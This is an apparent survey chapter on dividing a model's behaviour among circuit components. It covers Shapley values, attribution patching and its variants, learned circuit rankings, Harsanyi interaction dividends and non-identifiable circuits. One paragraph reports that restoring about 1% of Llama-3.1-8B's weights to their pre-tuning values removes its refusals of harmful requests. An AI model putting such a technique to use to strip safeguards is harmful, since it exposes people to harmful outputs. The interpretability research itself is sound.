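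### What the rules cost

An exact Shapley calculation for *n* parts requires the outcome for every combination of old and new parts, or 2ⁿ outcomes. That is 32 for five factors, about 67 million for the 26 heads of the name-task circuit, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping the inputs to reduce the computation. The 26 heads form seven groups, which have 128 combinations. Using the Owen value to divide each group's share among its heads brings the number of runs to 19,200.

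The straight-line rule takes much less computation for a neural network, because one backward pass gives the slopes for all the parts at once. Fifty steps take fifty passes, whether there are 26 parts or 26,000. An analyst can check for numerical error by comparing the sum of the shares with the total change, although errors in different parts may cancel. Log-mean weights need only the old and new values, but they can be used only with a known formula made of products.

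The usual way to estimate Shapley values for many parts is to draw orderings at random and average each part's contributions. The averages still add up exactly to the total, because the contributions in each ordering do. A thousand random orderings of the 26 heads take about 25,000 runs. The standard error of each average is the standard deviation of the part's contributions divided by the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

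With two bread shops, the price's contributions of 10, 20 and 40 have a standard deviation of about 12.5, so averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of about 1.25. Using 50 random orders and their reverses takes the same number of runs and reduces the standard error to 0.33. With this pairing, as with the polar forms, only the interaction among all three parts causes error. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the average, not the spread between the orders.

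## Circuit discovery methods that average

Computing exact Shapley values for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small is infeasible, so circuit researchers use averages that take less compute. Some methods average gradients at points between two prompts, and others average the effects of replacing whole sets of heads. Most rank components rather than assigning them shares that add up to the total effect.

### Slopes in place of patches

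GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with an estimate. One run on each prompt gives every component's two values, and one backward pass on the contrasting prompt gives the slope of the output score with respect to each component. Then:

estimated effect = (original value − contrasting value) × slope

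This takes about as much compute as four ordinary runs, however many components there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the same for connections. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the slope with respect to the receiver's input.

The estimates need not add up to the total, because a slope measured at one end leaves out the interactions. At the bread shop's old values, the slopes attribute 10 to the price and 20 to the loaves, for a total of 30 instead of the actual 40. At the new values they attribute 20 and 30, for a total of 50. Nanda also points out that scores add up within a layer but not across layers. The score of a head in layer 7 already includes that head's effects through layer 8, so adding the two layers counts some effects twice. Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates, which a researcher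 should then test with actual patching.

A slope can also give the wrong estimate for a single component. Suppose a component's value is 0 on the contrasting prompt and 2 on the original, and the score rises by 1 per unit until it hits a ceiling at 1. The true effect is 1, but the estimate is 2 using the slope at the contrasting end, which is 1, and 0 using the slope at the original end, which is 0.

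EAP-IG, a later version, applies the straight-line rule and averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. In the ceiling example, the slope averages 0.5 over the whole line, which gives the correct effect of 1. Averaging over five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, gives an estimate of 0.8.

Even with many points, the scores may not add up to the total change in the output. One common variant mixes the two prompts at the input and lets the components respond, so a component may change at an uneven rate. The method still multiplies the output's average slope with respect to the component by the component's total change. If the component is the square of the input, the output is the square of the component, and the input goes from 0 to 1, then the component carries the whole effect of 1 but gets a score of 2/3.

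### A route that depends on the model

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that the slopes along the straight line for one connection in the name task were close to zero in the first and last fifths of the line, so several of the five points gave the method almost no information. EAP-GP instead starts at the original value and takes steps of equal length, each in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output on the contrasting prompt. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that keep 2.5% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges.

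| Method | Where it takes the slopes | Name task | Later-year task | Time, name task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | One end | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 s |
| EAP-IG | Five points on a straight line | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 s |
| EAP-GP | Five points on the model's own route | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 s |

The choice of route therefore matters again, at least on the name task, although the straight-line rule had seemed to settle it. The new route produces better circuits, but its scores are harder to interpret as shares of an effect. In the ceiling example, the straight-line rule gives the right answer even though half of the line is flat, whereas a route confined to the steep half would wrongly give 2. An exact division along a curved route would also weight each slope by how far the component moves at that step, but EAP-GP uses the total change throughout. Its five steps of equal length also aren't guaranteed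 to end at the contrasting value.

Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. An estimate of a fixed integral should converge as the number of steps increases, so this worsening is another sign that the method is better understood as a search procedure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the later steps add noise.

### Query, key and value

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, calculate an exact Shapley value, but for a much smaller problem. They divide an attention head's importance among three players: its query, its keys and its values. The head has a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can attend to. The query and keys determine where the head attends, and the values determine what it copies.

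Let *S*(QK) be the head's importance when the query and key come from the original prompt and the value comes from the contrasting one, and similarly for the other combinations. The query's share is:

share of Q = ⅓ [*S*(Q) − *S*(none)] + ⅙ [*S*(QK) − *S*(K)] + ⅙ [*S*(QV) − *S*(V)] + ⅓ [*S*(QKV) − *S*(KV)]

The weights come from counting the six orderings of the query, key and value. The query comes first in two of them, last in two, second after the key in one, and second after the value in one. As an invented example, suppose the head contributes 3 with the contrasting value and 6 with the original one, but only if the query and key both come from the original prompt, and otherwise contributes nothing. The query then adds 6 when it comes last, 3 when it comes second after the key, and 0 in the other three orderings, so its share is 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/6 = 2.5. The key also gets 2.5 and the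 value gets 1, for a total of 6.

There are only eight combinations per head, and the method needs no backward pass. The total it divides is the head's importance, which is how far the change in the head's output points in a particular direction. To get this direction, Saurez and colleagues pass the two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model on their own and take the difference between the results in the last layer. The shares don't measure an effect on the model's output, because they ignore what later components do with the head's output. The method also treats each head as a separate game, so it ignores interactions between heads.

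In GPT-2 small, the name movers' importance came mostly from their queries, and the S-inhibition heads' importance came mostly from their keys. To find circuits, Saurez and colleagues combined these shares with the fraction of each head's query, key and value signal that each earlier component supplies. In all 11 combinations of model and task they tested, their circuits matched the full model's behaviour less closely than EAP-IG's did, usually by a few hundredths on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Compared with EAP's circuits, theirs were closer in one case, equal in three and less close in seven. The results don't show how much the Shapley weights helped, because the study didn't compare them with simpler weights.

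### Averaging over sets of heads

*Slaying the Hydra* averages over combinations of heads. Each random draw sorts the model's components into three groups: a set to patch, some later components that stay at their values from the unpatched run, and the rest, which respond normally. The effect of a draw is the fall in the output score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the average effect over many draws the witness-integrated set effect.

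The components held fixed are called witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit anything, the bottle survives without her throw. Similarly, holding later heads fixed in the name task ranks the name movers above their backups again.

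Patching in sets can also reveal a backup, but it gives less information about each head's role. Suppose head A writes the answer, and a later head B writes it only if A fails. Patching either head alone has no effect. Patching both has an effect of 1, but this doesn't show which head normally writes the answer. Patching A while keeping B inactive also has an effect of 1, which shows that A does.

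To rank single heads, the paper describes a sampler that draws sets of each size uniformly. For each size, it subtracts the average effect of the sets without the head from the average effect of the sets with it, and then it averages these differences over the sizes. This is closer to a direct Shapley calculation than it looks. If the analyst holds nothing fixed and covers every set of every size from 1 to *n* − 1, simple algebra gives:

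Shapley value = total / *n* + (*n* − 1)/*n* × sampler's score

In the example with two bread shops, changing the price alone adds 10, while changing either of the other factors alone adds 20, so the difference for the price is −10. Pairs that include the price add 40 and the remaining pair adds 60, a difference of −20. The price's score is the average of these differences, −15. Its Shapley value is 100/3 − (2/3) × 15, or 23.3. The scores add up to zero, but they put the parts in the same order as the Shapley values do.

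The obstacle is sampling error, which is worst for the smallest and largest sets. A random set of one head contains a given head of GPT-2 small once in 144 draws on average, so a thousand draws include that head about seven times. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the sampler required too much computation for larger models, and they do not report its sampling error. All their main results come from a learned method instead.

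### Learning which sets to draw

The learned method is called JuntaLearner. It gives every head an inclusion score, starting at zero, and then repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the inclusion scores and take the *k* highest heads as the set to patch. Draw several sets in this way.
2. For each set, choose a fraction of the later heads (none, half or all) to hold fixed.
3. Patch each set on the same batch of prompts and measure the effect.
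4. Raise the inclusion scores of heads that would increase the effect, using slopes from a smooth approximation of step 1.
5. When the top of the ranking stops changing, or after a set number of steps, move to a smaller *k*.

In GPT-2 small, *k* decreases from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1. Large sets can detect heads that matter only together, and small ones separate them. The final ranking adds up each head's slopes over the whole run, after rescaling each step and capping unusually large values. It does not use the inclusion scores themselves because the training algorithm rescales every head's updates, which hides the size of each head's effect.

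The result is not a Shapley value because, as training goes on, the draws favour heads that have already done well. The method therefore increasingly evaluates each head alongside the current highest-scoring heads instead of across all possible combinations. The researcher also chooses the set sizes, the fraction of witnesses, the cap, and whether to maximise the noising effect alone or combine it with the denoising effect.

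### One order for every circuit size

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, also learn a score for every component, but they replace what is outside the circuit instead of the circuit itself. Each training step draws a circuit size *k* at random, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components. A formula turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*, and each component's output becomes:

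weight × its own value + (1 − weight) × its value on the contrasting prompt

The step then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because *k* keeps changing, the method has to find a single order that works at every size, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

In its first step, the method is a version of the straight-line rule. The scores start out equal, so every component has the same weight, *t*, and averaging over *k* moves them all together from one prompt to the other. With many components and ordinary gradient descent, a component's expected score after that step is proportional to its average slope effect along this line, weighted by 6*t*(1 − *t*), minus the mean of these averages over all components. In the bread shop example, subtracting the mean turns 15 and 25 into −5 and 5. The choice of circuit sizes also affects the average, because drawing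 small circuits more often would put more weight on the part of the line near the contrasting prompt.

After the first step, the components move at different rates and the link weakens. Adding 100 to every final score would leave the circuits unchanged, so the scores do not divide up an effect.

### Kill and net

A circuit that preserves a behaviour on its own may not be one whose removal stops it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add two measures to faithfulness. The first, kill, measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the researcher replaces the circuit:

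kill = (fall in the score from replacing the circuit) / (fall from replacing all candidate heads)

For the 26-head circuit in the earlier experiment with the name task, this would be 4.75 / 3.68, or about 1.29. The second measure, net, subtracts the damage to other tasks:

net = kill on the target task, at most 1 − average kill on the other tasks, counting negative values as 0

If replacing that circuit gave a kill of 0.3 on one other task and −0.1 on another, its net would be 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A method that finds heads the model needs for every task gets a high kill but a low net.

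The comparison covered five tasks: the name task, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction, and tracking which object is in which box. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over all 15 combinations of task and model. Each score also averages over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits and no credit for values above 1.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
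|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head alone | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching heads one at a time. The top row overstates its performance, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried between 24 and 76 settings for each combination and picked the best by the same scores shown in the table. Holding later heads fixed contributes nothing to the second row, since the setting chosen for each model uses no witnesses. According to a statistical model fitted to the runs, training on shrinking sets instead of single heads improved all three measures on all three models, but each improvement was smaller than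 one standard deviation of its estimate.

The clearer advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, patching every head was faster.

EAP-IG's results on Qwen3-1.7B show why net is useful. The method matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three tasks because it repeatedly selected the same heads for different tasks.

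Matryoshka Attribution does well on faithfulness, which is what its training rewards. Its average score on a public benchmark is 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve and has no upper limit. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits' outputs favour the right answer far more strongly than the model's do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the method's published circuits on 12 combinations from the benchmark, using a measure that penalises overshooting and has a maximum total of 12. Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0 and JuntaLearner scored 9.1.

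Arora and colleagues recognise the problem with the benchmark score and propose another measure, which checks how often small circuits still rank the right answer higher. On that measure, their method beats the straight-line rule or comes close, depending on the units. They also find that the better and worse methods disagree mainly about MLPs and much less about attention heads. A claim about which heads matter may therefore depend less on the method than a claim about MLPs does.

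The same method can rank weights instead of components. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after the training that taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They restored the highest-ranked 1% of weights to their earlier values. The model's harmful compliance score rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. This is good evidence that changing those weights is enough to remove refusals, though changing other sets of weights might also remove them.

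### Passing credit back to causes

The straight-line rule gives nothing to a part that acts only through another part on the list. Suppose a model reads gene 2 but not gene 1, and gene 1 controls gene 2 in the cell. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, want gene 1 to get credit. Their method takes a causal graph of the inputs and splits each input's movement into the part its causes explain and a remainder:

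change in gene 2 = (slope of gene 2 with respect to gene 1) × (change in gene 1) + remainder

If gene 1 rises by 4, gene 2 rises by 10, and each unit of gene 1 raises gene 2 by 2, then gene 1 accounts for 8 of gene 2's 10-unit rise. If the output equals gene 2, the straight-line rule attributes all 10 to gene 2, while the causal version attributes 8 to gene 1 and 2 to gene 2. Michiels and colleagues describe this as routing the path along the causal graph. The inputs still move along the same straight line, but the graph changes which input is credited for each movement.

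The shares add up to the total as before, but the method deliberately drops the rule that a part the model never uses gets no share. On artificial data with known causes, its ranking of the first causes almost perfectly matched the true effects. It took minutes, while a Shapley method that also uses the causal graph took hours. In simulated cells, it was the best of the tested methods at finding the genes that drive development. In real immune cells, it ranked the controlling genes higher than the straight-line rule did, but it was worse at finding the genes whose activity had changed most.

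Michiels and colleagues tested the method on a model's inputs, not on circuits. The causal order in a transformer is known, since earlier layers feed later ones, but the prompt completely determines every component's value, leaving no remainder. A version that traced every chain of causes to its start would therefore give all the credit to the prompt and none to the heads. A researcher would have to decide how far back to pass the credit.

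## Reporting interactions and ranges beside the average

An average over orderings gives one number per component, and different systems can produce the same numbers. In the two toy models of noising and denoising, for example, each of the two components has a Shapley value of one half, whether either one is enough for the answer or both are needed. But to stop the behaviour, an engineer has to remove both components if either is enough, and only one if both are needed.

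Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, raises this objection to studies of income inequality. After German reunification in 1990, unemployment in East Germany rose sharply, and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Higher unemployment would have had almost no effect on the income distribution under the old, nearly equal incomes, but it had a very large effect under the new ones. An average of the two effects describes neither situation, so Biewen recommends reporting the interaction separately.

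### An interaction term for every set of parts

The economist John Harsanyi defined the necessary quantities in 1959, in work on cooperative games. Let *v*(*S*) again be the effect of changing only the parts in the set *S*. The Harsanyi dividend of *S* is what remains of that effect after subtracting the dividends of all smaller sets:

*d*(*S*) = *v*(*S*) − sum of *d*(*T*) over all smaller sets *T* inside *S*

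The dividend for a single part is the effect of changing that part alone, and the dividend for a pair is the interaction. In the bread example, the dividends are 10 for the price, 20 for the loaves and 10 for the two together. Unlike the Shapley values, the dividends distinguish component pairs where either component is enough (1, 1 and −1) from those where the answer needs both (0, 0 and 1).

The dividends of *S* and all its smaller subsets add up to *v*(*S*), so the dividends contain the same information as a full table of effects. They are also unique once the analyst has fixed the baseline and the list of parts. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, shows how to calculate them from the smallest sets upwards by solving one equation with one unknown for each new set.

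The six orders that Harrison and colleagues published for the Pacific trade reforms are enough to calculate all seven dividends for North America (in millions of dollars):

| Packages in place | Effect on welfare | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | −6,611 | −6,611 |
| Inward | −13,994 | −13,994 |
| Outward | 13,134 | 13,134 |
| Internal and inward | −16,719 | 3,886 |
| Internal and outward | 11,325 | 4,802 |
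| Inward and outward | −5,014 | −4,154 |
| All three | −2,252 | 685 |

For example, the internal and inward packages together change welfare by −16,719. Their separate effects add up to −20,605, so their dividend is 3,886. The seven dividends add up to the total loss of 2,252.

An ordering gives each dividend in full to whichever of its members changes last. The internal package therefore contributes −6,611 if it goes first, −6,611 + 3,886 = −2,725 if only the inward package precedes it, and −6,611 + 3,886 + 4,802 + 685 = 2,762 if it goes last. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among its members:

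internal package's share = −6,611 + 3,886/2 + 4,802/2 + 685/3 ≈ −2,039

This is the average over the six orders.

The inward package has large interactions with both other packages, 3,886 and −4,154, but they almost cancel in the average. Its Shapley value of −13,900 is therefore within 1% of its separate effect, which misleadingly suggests that it hardly interacts with them.

### Leaving the interaction undivided

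Biewen applied the same formula to the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. Changes in what the labour market paid for people's characteristics would alone have produced 35.1% of the rise, changes in taxes 25.1%, and everything else 49.4%. The interaction between pay and taxes was −12.1%, with a standard error of 3.3. Every other interaction was smaller than its standard error.

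The interaction is negative because the changes in pay left more households too poor to pay income tax, so the tax reforms, which lowered tax rates, affected fewer people. The Shapley value for taxes, 19.8%, includes half of this interaction, but that figure alone doesn't show that the reforms' effect depended on the labour market.

Biewen also proves that all orderings agree only if every interaction is zero. If a part contributes the same amount in every ordering, that amount must be its separate effect, because every part goes first in some ordering. If this holds for all parts, the effect of any set is the sum of its parts' separate effects, so every interaction is zero.

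Dividends also make it easy to merge parts. To treat the internal and inward packages as one, an analyst adds their separate effects and their interaction, which gives −16,719. The merged package's interaction with the outward package is 4,802 − 4,154 + 685 = 1,333. This sum is modest only because two large interactions nearly cancel, so the detailed table is still worth publishing.

Not all economists want to keep the interactions separate. Fernández Vázquez, Los and Ramos Carvajal, in *Using Additional Information in Structural Decomposition Analysis*, object that with more than two factors, many of these terms have no straightforward interpretation. They prefer to divide the interactions using data from the years in between. In their method, each factor follows the path

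old value + change × *t*^θ

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. A factor with a small θ changes early, and one with a large θ changes late. Factor *i* gets the fraction θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ) of its interaction with factor *j*. In the earlier example of loaves that lag behind the price, the price has a θ of 1 and the loaves a θ of 2, so the price gets a third of the interaction.

Fernández Vázquez and colleagues tested this on labour costs in 21 Spanish sectors between 1980 and 1994, using figures for final demand in 1990. In about a third of the sectors, the best-fitting path was an extreme one, with demand changing entirely at the start or the end. Final demand's contribution to labour costs in the energy sector was 20.5% smaller than the average over orderings. Equal division therefore described some sectors poorly. But the estimates were also unstable. When they added figures for 1986, θ rose from 0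 to 0.90 in construction and from 0.30 to 6.71 in metal products.

This method makes sense for changes that took place over time. Nothing happens between two prompts, so a researcher has no intermediate data to show which attention head changed first.

### Ranges and signs

The objection about interpretation is harder to dismiss as the number of parts grows. Ten parts have 1,023 dividends and twelve have 4,095, too many for anyone to read. A shorter report can give the lowest and highest contribution of each part across all orderings, and whether the sign is always the same:

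| Package | Average | Lowest | Highest | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | −2,039 | −6,611 | 2,762 | Varies |
| Inward | −13,900 | −18,148 | −10,108 | Always negative |
| Outward | 13,686 | 8,980 | 17,936 | Always positive |

The internal package lowers welfare in only four of the six orders, so its negative average is not enough to call it harmful.

A sign that holds in every ordering also holds in every weighted average of the orderings. Dehez describes a larger family of rules that can divide each dividend among its members in any proportions. Under these rules, the inward package's share could range from −18,148 to −9,423 and the outward package's from 8,980 to 18,621, so neither sign changes.

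Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, made the measurements needed for such a report on a circuit. They tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the name-task circuit in GPT-2 small, replacing the absent heads' outputs with means. The table shows how much each head adds to the score when the other nine are all absent, and the least and most it adds to any combination of them.

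| Head | Group | Alone | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| L7H3 | S-inhibition | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| L7H9 | S-inhibition | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
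| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads help in every combination. The name movers, which write the answer, help in some and hurt in others. The previous-token head's effect also changes sign, though its lowest value is close to zero. So in this experiment, a researcher can claim that L8H6 supports the right name whatever the order, but not that L9H6 does, although both belong to the published circuit.

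The interaction between two parts can also depend on the other parts. The interaction between the internal and inward trade packages is 3,886 while the rest of the world keeps its barriers, and 3,886 + 685 = 4,571 after it removes them. Aghilar and colleagues found that name movers tend to reinforce each other in some combinations and duplicate each other in others, so "redundant" would describe only some of such a pair's behaviour.

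Analysts who measure only pairwise interactions can miss a three-way interaction completely. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an odd number of three switches are on, and 0 otherwise. All three are on, and the analyst tests each combination by leaving its switches on and setting the rest at random. The output is 1 when all three stay on and averages one half in every other case. The dividends for individual switches and pairs are therefore zero, and the three-way dividend is one half. Aghilar and colleagues prove that common pairwise scores for this case are either zero or an artificial ±1/4.

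### When a settled sign can still change

The dividends in the three-switch example also depend heavily on the baseline. If the analyst turns switches off instead of setting them at random, the dividends become 1 for each switch, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three. Comparing orderings within one baseline would not reveal this dependence. Similarly, the baseline for the trade figures is an economy that already includes the North American Free Trade Agreement, so the signs might differ without it.

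A group's effect can have a different sign from the effects of some of its members. The inward package combines the reforms of nine regions, and some of those reforms may help North America even though the package always hurts it. However, if every member raises the outcome in every ordering, the group does too.

Gradual changes can also give a different sign. In the example of 4*xy*(1 − *y*), every ordering gives both variables 0, but the straight-line rule does not. Harrison and colleagues suspected that for a quadratic model the orderings would include the extreme answers from all reasonable routes, but they did not prove it, and their trade model is not quadratic. The straight-line rule does give the inward and outward packages the same signs as the orderings, at −14,887 and 13,608 million dollars, which is a useful check but covers only one gradual route.

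### Sampling error

In a circuit, each entry in the table is an average over prompts, so it has an error. A head's contribution is the difference between two entries, a pair interaction combines four, and a dividend for *k* parts combines 2*ᵏ*. If the entries have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.03 for a contribution, 0.04 for a pair interaction, and 1.28 for a twelve-part dividend. Aghilar and colleagues cancel much of the noise in a pair interaction by using the same random replacement values for all four combinations. Even so, the highest-order terms will often be too noisy to interpret.

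Researchers sometimes ignore interactions below a threshold to avoid reporting noise, but small interactions can add up. Yavuz tested groups of 12 neurons on questions that need two steps of reasoning. In one test, copying the neurons' values from a question about the main character of *The Lion King* into a harder question changed Qwen3-1.7B's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz counted a pair of neurons as interacting if its interaction exceeded both 5% of the group's effect and three times the measurement noise. Only 4 of 726 pairs did. Yet sets of neurons typically had about 22% less effect than the sum of their members' separate effects. A group of 12 has 66 pairs, so an average shortfall of a third of a percent per pair would be enough to explain this.

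Among hundreds of noisy contributions, the lowest and highest are likely to be those with the largest errors, which makes the range look too wide. If the researcher tests only some combinations, the sample may miss the true extremes and make the range too narrow. One negative contribution shows that a head does not always help, unless the value is due to measurement noise, but a sample with only positive contributions doesn't prove that the head always helps.

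He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The price of knowing how a network computes* how often selection of this kind leads to false claims. They measured all 16,384 combinations of 14 heads in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture. For each combination, they tested whether copying the heads' outputs from another prompt made the model give that prompt's answer more often than some threshold. When even the best combination was just below the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly put a combination above it 38% of the time. They instead keep collecting data until the evidence for a specific claim is strong enough, which limits the rate of false claims to 5%. Testing the claim directly took at most a quarter of the data needed to estimate the whole mechanism, and sometimes less than a hundredth.

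### What to report for a circuit

With up to about 12 parts, a researcher can test every combination and publish the full table, so readers can calculate the result for any ordering or average themselves. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) presents such results compactly for groups of seven and nine neurons, plotting the effect of every subset on 100 prompts and showing the best and worst subset for each number of neurons removed.

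For larger circuits, the researcher has to sample orders. A sample of 300 random orders has a 95% chance of including at least one of the lowest 1% of contributions for a given part. But a head might do harm only in one rare combination that the sample misses, so the researcher should also test each head alone and with all the others present, and look for combinations that reverse the sign of its contribution.

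Grouping the parts keeps the number of interactions manageable. The seven groups in the name-task circuit form only 21 pairs, so a researcher can measure them all. Knowledge of the task can also suggest which pairs to test first. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) measured interactions between the tokens of a sentence in the language models GPT-2 and BERT. Nearby tokens interacted more strongly than distant ones, and tokens in the same idiom often interacted more than other pairs. However, the score used has no sign, so it can't distinguish parts that duplicate each other from parts that work only together.

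A report on a circuit could therefore contain:

1. **Setting:** the baseline, replacement values, output measure and list of parts.
2. **Each part:** its separate effect, its average, its lowest and highest contributions, and the percentage of orderings in which it helps.
3. **Interactions:** the dividends for pairs of groups, and any larger terms that clearly exceed their errors.
4. **Coverage:** whether the range comes from all combinations or a sample, and how the researcher chose the sample.
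5. **Error:** standard errors over prompts, with the extreme combinations measured again on new prompts.
6. **Other choices:** the signs under a second replacement value, a different grouping of the parts and one gradual route.

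## Looking for other circuits that do the same job

A full table of contributions covers every ordering of a fixed list of parts, but it leaves out parts that aren't on the list. Aghilar and colleagues chose their ten heads from the published circuit for the name task. Even a perfect division of the score among those ten would not show whether some of GPT-2 small's other 134 heads could produce the same answer.

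Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine it. Knowing that two numbers add up to 5 doesn't identify either of them. In the same way, a circuit is non-identifiable if several circuits pass all the tests a researcher applies.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every possible explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

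They tried two ways of explaining the network. One starts with a circuit that reproduces the outputs and then interprets each neuron as a logic gate, such as one that checks whether both inputs are on. The other starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they copied an intermediate value from one run into another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed.

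| Question | Criterion | Explanations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit? | It gives the right output on every test input | 85 |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Each neuron's values fit a logic gate applied to its inputs | 536 per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm? | Copied values have the same effect in the algorithm and the network | Both of the two they tried |
| Which neurons carry it out? | The same | 159 placements for the two algorithms together |

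None of the four criteria singled out one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered these numbers, but only up to about four functions.

For a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could enumerate circuits only in the last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits there, and each could be combined with any valid circuit for the earlier layers.

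These counts include many near-duplicates. Adding a connection that changes nothing to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, which is counted separately. The algorithms can also be very similar. One requires that at least one input is on and that the two are not both on. Another rules out the cases where both are on and where neither is. In one network, both algorithms matched the same two neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed, and most people would call that one algorithm. But a third neuron could replace one of the two, so the location was ambiguous even without the duplicates.

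### Subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz made an exhaustive count possible in ordinary language models by looking at only 12 neurons at a time, with a separate group of 12 for each two-step question. In the Lion King example, the answer "flips" if the values copied from the simpler question make the model score the intermediate step (Simba) above the right answer (Scar). Groups of 12 randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer.

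Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group for minimal sufficient sets, meaning subsets that flip the answer but contain no smaller subset that does. An early version of the check removed only one neuron at a time, so it could wrongly accept a set as minimal. For example, neuron A might flip the answer alone, while B and C each cancel A's effect but cancel each other when both are present. Then A, B and C together flip the answer and no pair of them does, so the trio would pass as minimal even though A is sufficient alone.

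| Model | Questions that the full group flips | Smallest flipping subset: median (range) | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 (1–6) | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 2 (1–8) | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 2 (1–7) | 7 of 8 |

Disjoint subsets have no neuron in common, so on those questions no neuron in the group is indispensable for flipping the answer.

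Disjoint subsets were more common when the right answer's logit had a smaller lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead of less than 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. This result is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the Qwen data. The questions with small leads may also differ in other ways.

Simple arithmetic would produce such a pattern. Suppose four neurons each shift the logits by 2. If the lead is 3, any two neurons are enough, so the four form two disjoint pairs. If the lead is 5, three are needed, and any two groups of three overlap. Disjoint subsets may therefore show only that the answer was easy to change, not that the model has two mechanisms. The subsets are also sufficient only in a limited sense, because they change the answer while the rest of the model runs normally. They might not pass a faithfulness test.

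### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Yavuz cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, in which Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched all of GPT-2 for circuits that still work when every other edge carries zero. After finding one, they looked for alternatives by repeating the search with a penalty for reusing its edges.

On the name task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both ranked the right name higher every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. The circuits overlapped much more in heads and MLPs than in edges, so they often connect the same components differently.

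The second circuit is not a backup for the first. Removing the first circuit's edges from the full model cut accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first are crucial, or the remaining edges outside the second circuit interfere with it.

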